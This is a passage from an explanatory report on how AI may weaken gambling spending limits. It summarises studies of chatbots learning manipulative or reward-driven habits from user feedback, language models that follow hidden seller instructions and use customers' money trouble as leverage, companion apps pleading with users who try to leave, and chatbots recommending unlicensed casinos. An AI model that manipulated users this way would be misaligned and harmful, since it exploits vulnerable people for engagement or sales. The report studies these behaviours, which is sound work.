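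The greater difficulty is the company's conflict of interest. ACMA warns that companies may put engagement and revenue ahead of harm reduction. One focus group participant proposed adding a second model to the marketing software to reject any offer likely to produce compulsive play. Nobody in the discussion described a company that had done this, and it would presumably reduce revenue.

Sellers sometimes fail to apply simple rules because they have little interest in doing so, even when the rules need no sophisticated technology. In March 2025, Britain's gambling regulator fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, partly because the company had failed to identify a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days as possibly at risk. A running total of the customer's stakes would have been enough to detect this spending.

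AI can also weaken the identity checks that limits depend on. According to Ghaharian and colleagues, the British regulator has reported increasingly sophisticated attempts to get past customer checks with AI-generated documents, deepfake videos and face swaps. The regulator is mainly worried about money laundering, but a gambler with a convincing false identity would also get a new spending limit.

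### Chatbots that learn from their users

A conversational model can adapt to the person it is talking to. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues found that language models trained on user feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation. Later work has applied this kind of training to live products, with less consistent results.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "love" reactions that users can attach to its replies. Only about one message in a thousand receives one, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, trained with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on the love score. Each version answered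 at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love score | Change in love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and began to end conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The training therefore rewarded farewells, and the most heavily tuned version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

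This is good evidence that a chatbot can learn an unwanted habit from a signal that looks harmless. The habit shortened conversations, so it is not evidence that user feedback makes chatbots prolong them. Meta had chosen the signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. A company that rewarded longer conversations directly would probably get different habits.

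Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) came closer to optimizing for return visits in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, such as gaining an insight, agreeing with the chatbot or coming back within a few days, and tested different combinations of these as rewards on simulated users.

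Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that a balanced mix of 26 signals produced. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers interpret as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding longer messages instead drew out more distress and rumination.

The company tested only the balanced version on real users. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group, the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more insight and more positive feelings. Returning to a mental-health service may well be good for the user, but the researchers acknowledge that a company that cares only about engagement could use the same method.

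A daily cap does little to restrain a system that is good at bringing people back. Suppose a user who spends the full 30 minutes allowed per day starts visiting seven days a week instead of five. Weekly use rises from two and a half hours to three and a half without exceeding the daily limit. A weekly cap of two and a half hours would prevent that increase.

### Assistants with a seller's instructions

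A company can make a chatbot sell by telling it what to promote, without training it. In 2025 Sportsbet launched a chatbot that imitated a football commentator, and ACMA cites a news report that the bot was trained to promote the company "subtly".

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 language models behave under such instructions. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, recorded which option each model recommended on its own, and then told the model to steer the customer towards the other one. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

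To test whether models press vulnerable people harder, the researchers paired each message with one that said the opposite. One customer might say that money was extremely tight, and the other that money was not an issue. Across the nine models with downloadable weights, the instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for those without. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points.

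Of the 15 models, 14 followed the seller's goal and 12 used distress or money trouble to support it. This behavior is avoidable, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the seller's option in at most 2.1% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini promoted the goal fairly often but was less likely to use money trouble as leverage than to use the lack of it. The newest Gemini model in the test showed a larger effect than the open models, about 20 points for both anxiety and money trouble.

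The customers were synthetic, so the study does not show whether people would have followed the advice. Other experiments suggest that some would. Jiang and colleagues cite one by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing a worse option by five to eight times, while participants still rated them as helpful. However, the number of manipulative replies is a poor measure of the harm they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested conversations about finance, health and public policy with 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States. How often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

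A budget limit may be at risk when a customer asks the seller's assistant about changing it. A gambler who says that money is tight has a good reason to keep the limit, but an assistant with a sales target could present a higher limit as a chance to win the money back. That would threaten both the choice of the amount and the condition that a user can't lift the limit in the moment. This is an inference, because none of the study's scenarios involved gambling or a spending limit.

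### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps provide evidence of what chatbots say when a user tries to stop. De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps, after only four exchanges of messages. They judged an average of 37% of replies manipulative across five of the apps, with 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on well-being and is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its legal charter.

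The audit doesn't show where the tactics came from. They might result from training on engagement, from the company's instructions, or from the dramatic personalities of particular characters. Two years earlier, Chai had published a method for making its chatbot more engaging, yet of the five apps that used such tactics, it used them least often. That is a reason to doubt that engagement training alone explains the differences between the apps.

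The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
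| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints at something left unsaid | 3.60 | 98 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one. The hint was the most effective, but it added only 82 seconds on average. At that rate, one such reply a day would add about eight hours over a year, but the effect would probably fade as users came to recognize the trick. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only long enough to be polite.

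A hard stop makes these tactics pointless at the end of a session, because the app closes no matter what the chatbot says. If the user can dismiss the limit, as with TikTok's one-hour prompt, the chatbot can still argue against stopping while the user is deciding. Researchers have observed chatbots pleading when users say goodbye, but nobody appears to have tested what companion apps say when a time limit is about to expire or when a user asks how to switch it off.

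### General chatbots and unlicensed casinos

A chatbot can weaken a limit even if its maker earns nothing from the user's losses. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a two-week test in which reporters from the journalism group Investigate Europe questioned seven leading chatbots in ten European countries, in the local languages. The reporters sometimes asked only for casinos with good bonuses, and at other times for casinos without age or identity checks, or outside the national schemes that let people exclude themselves from gambling.

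Three-quarters of the replies recommended casinos with no European licence. When reporters asked about casinos outside Britain's self-exclusion scheme, all seven chatbots named some. Google's Gemini praised cryptocurrency casinos for their "lack of rigid limits", which might appeal to a gambler who has just reached a limit. Some replies included warnings, and Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed companies. OpenAI said ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that in this case it had given factual information and lawful alternatives.

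The article does not give the number of questions, and many of them asked for the kind of site that the chatbots then named. The 75% therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see such a recommendation. But harmless questions could produce the same result. When reporters in Greece asked for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT listed ten, all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist.

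These chatbots were answering requests, and nothing suggests that anyone had trained them to increase gambling revenue. Paulo Dimas, who heads a Portuguese AI research organization, blames the many promotional pages that illegal casinos put online, which the models learn from. Sellers may also be trying to influence the answers more directly. A participant in the Massachusetts focus groups said that affiliates, marketers who earn money by sending customers to gambling sites, were already experimenting with this.

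Chatbots that recommend uncapped casinos threaten the condition that a limit must cover close substitutes. The test showed that chatbots will name these casinos, but not whether people who reach a limit ask for them or go on to gamble there. Even without knowing this, chatbot companies could remove much of the risk by checking the casinos their chatbots recommend against regulators' lists of licensed companies.
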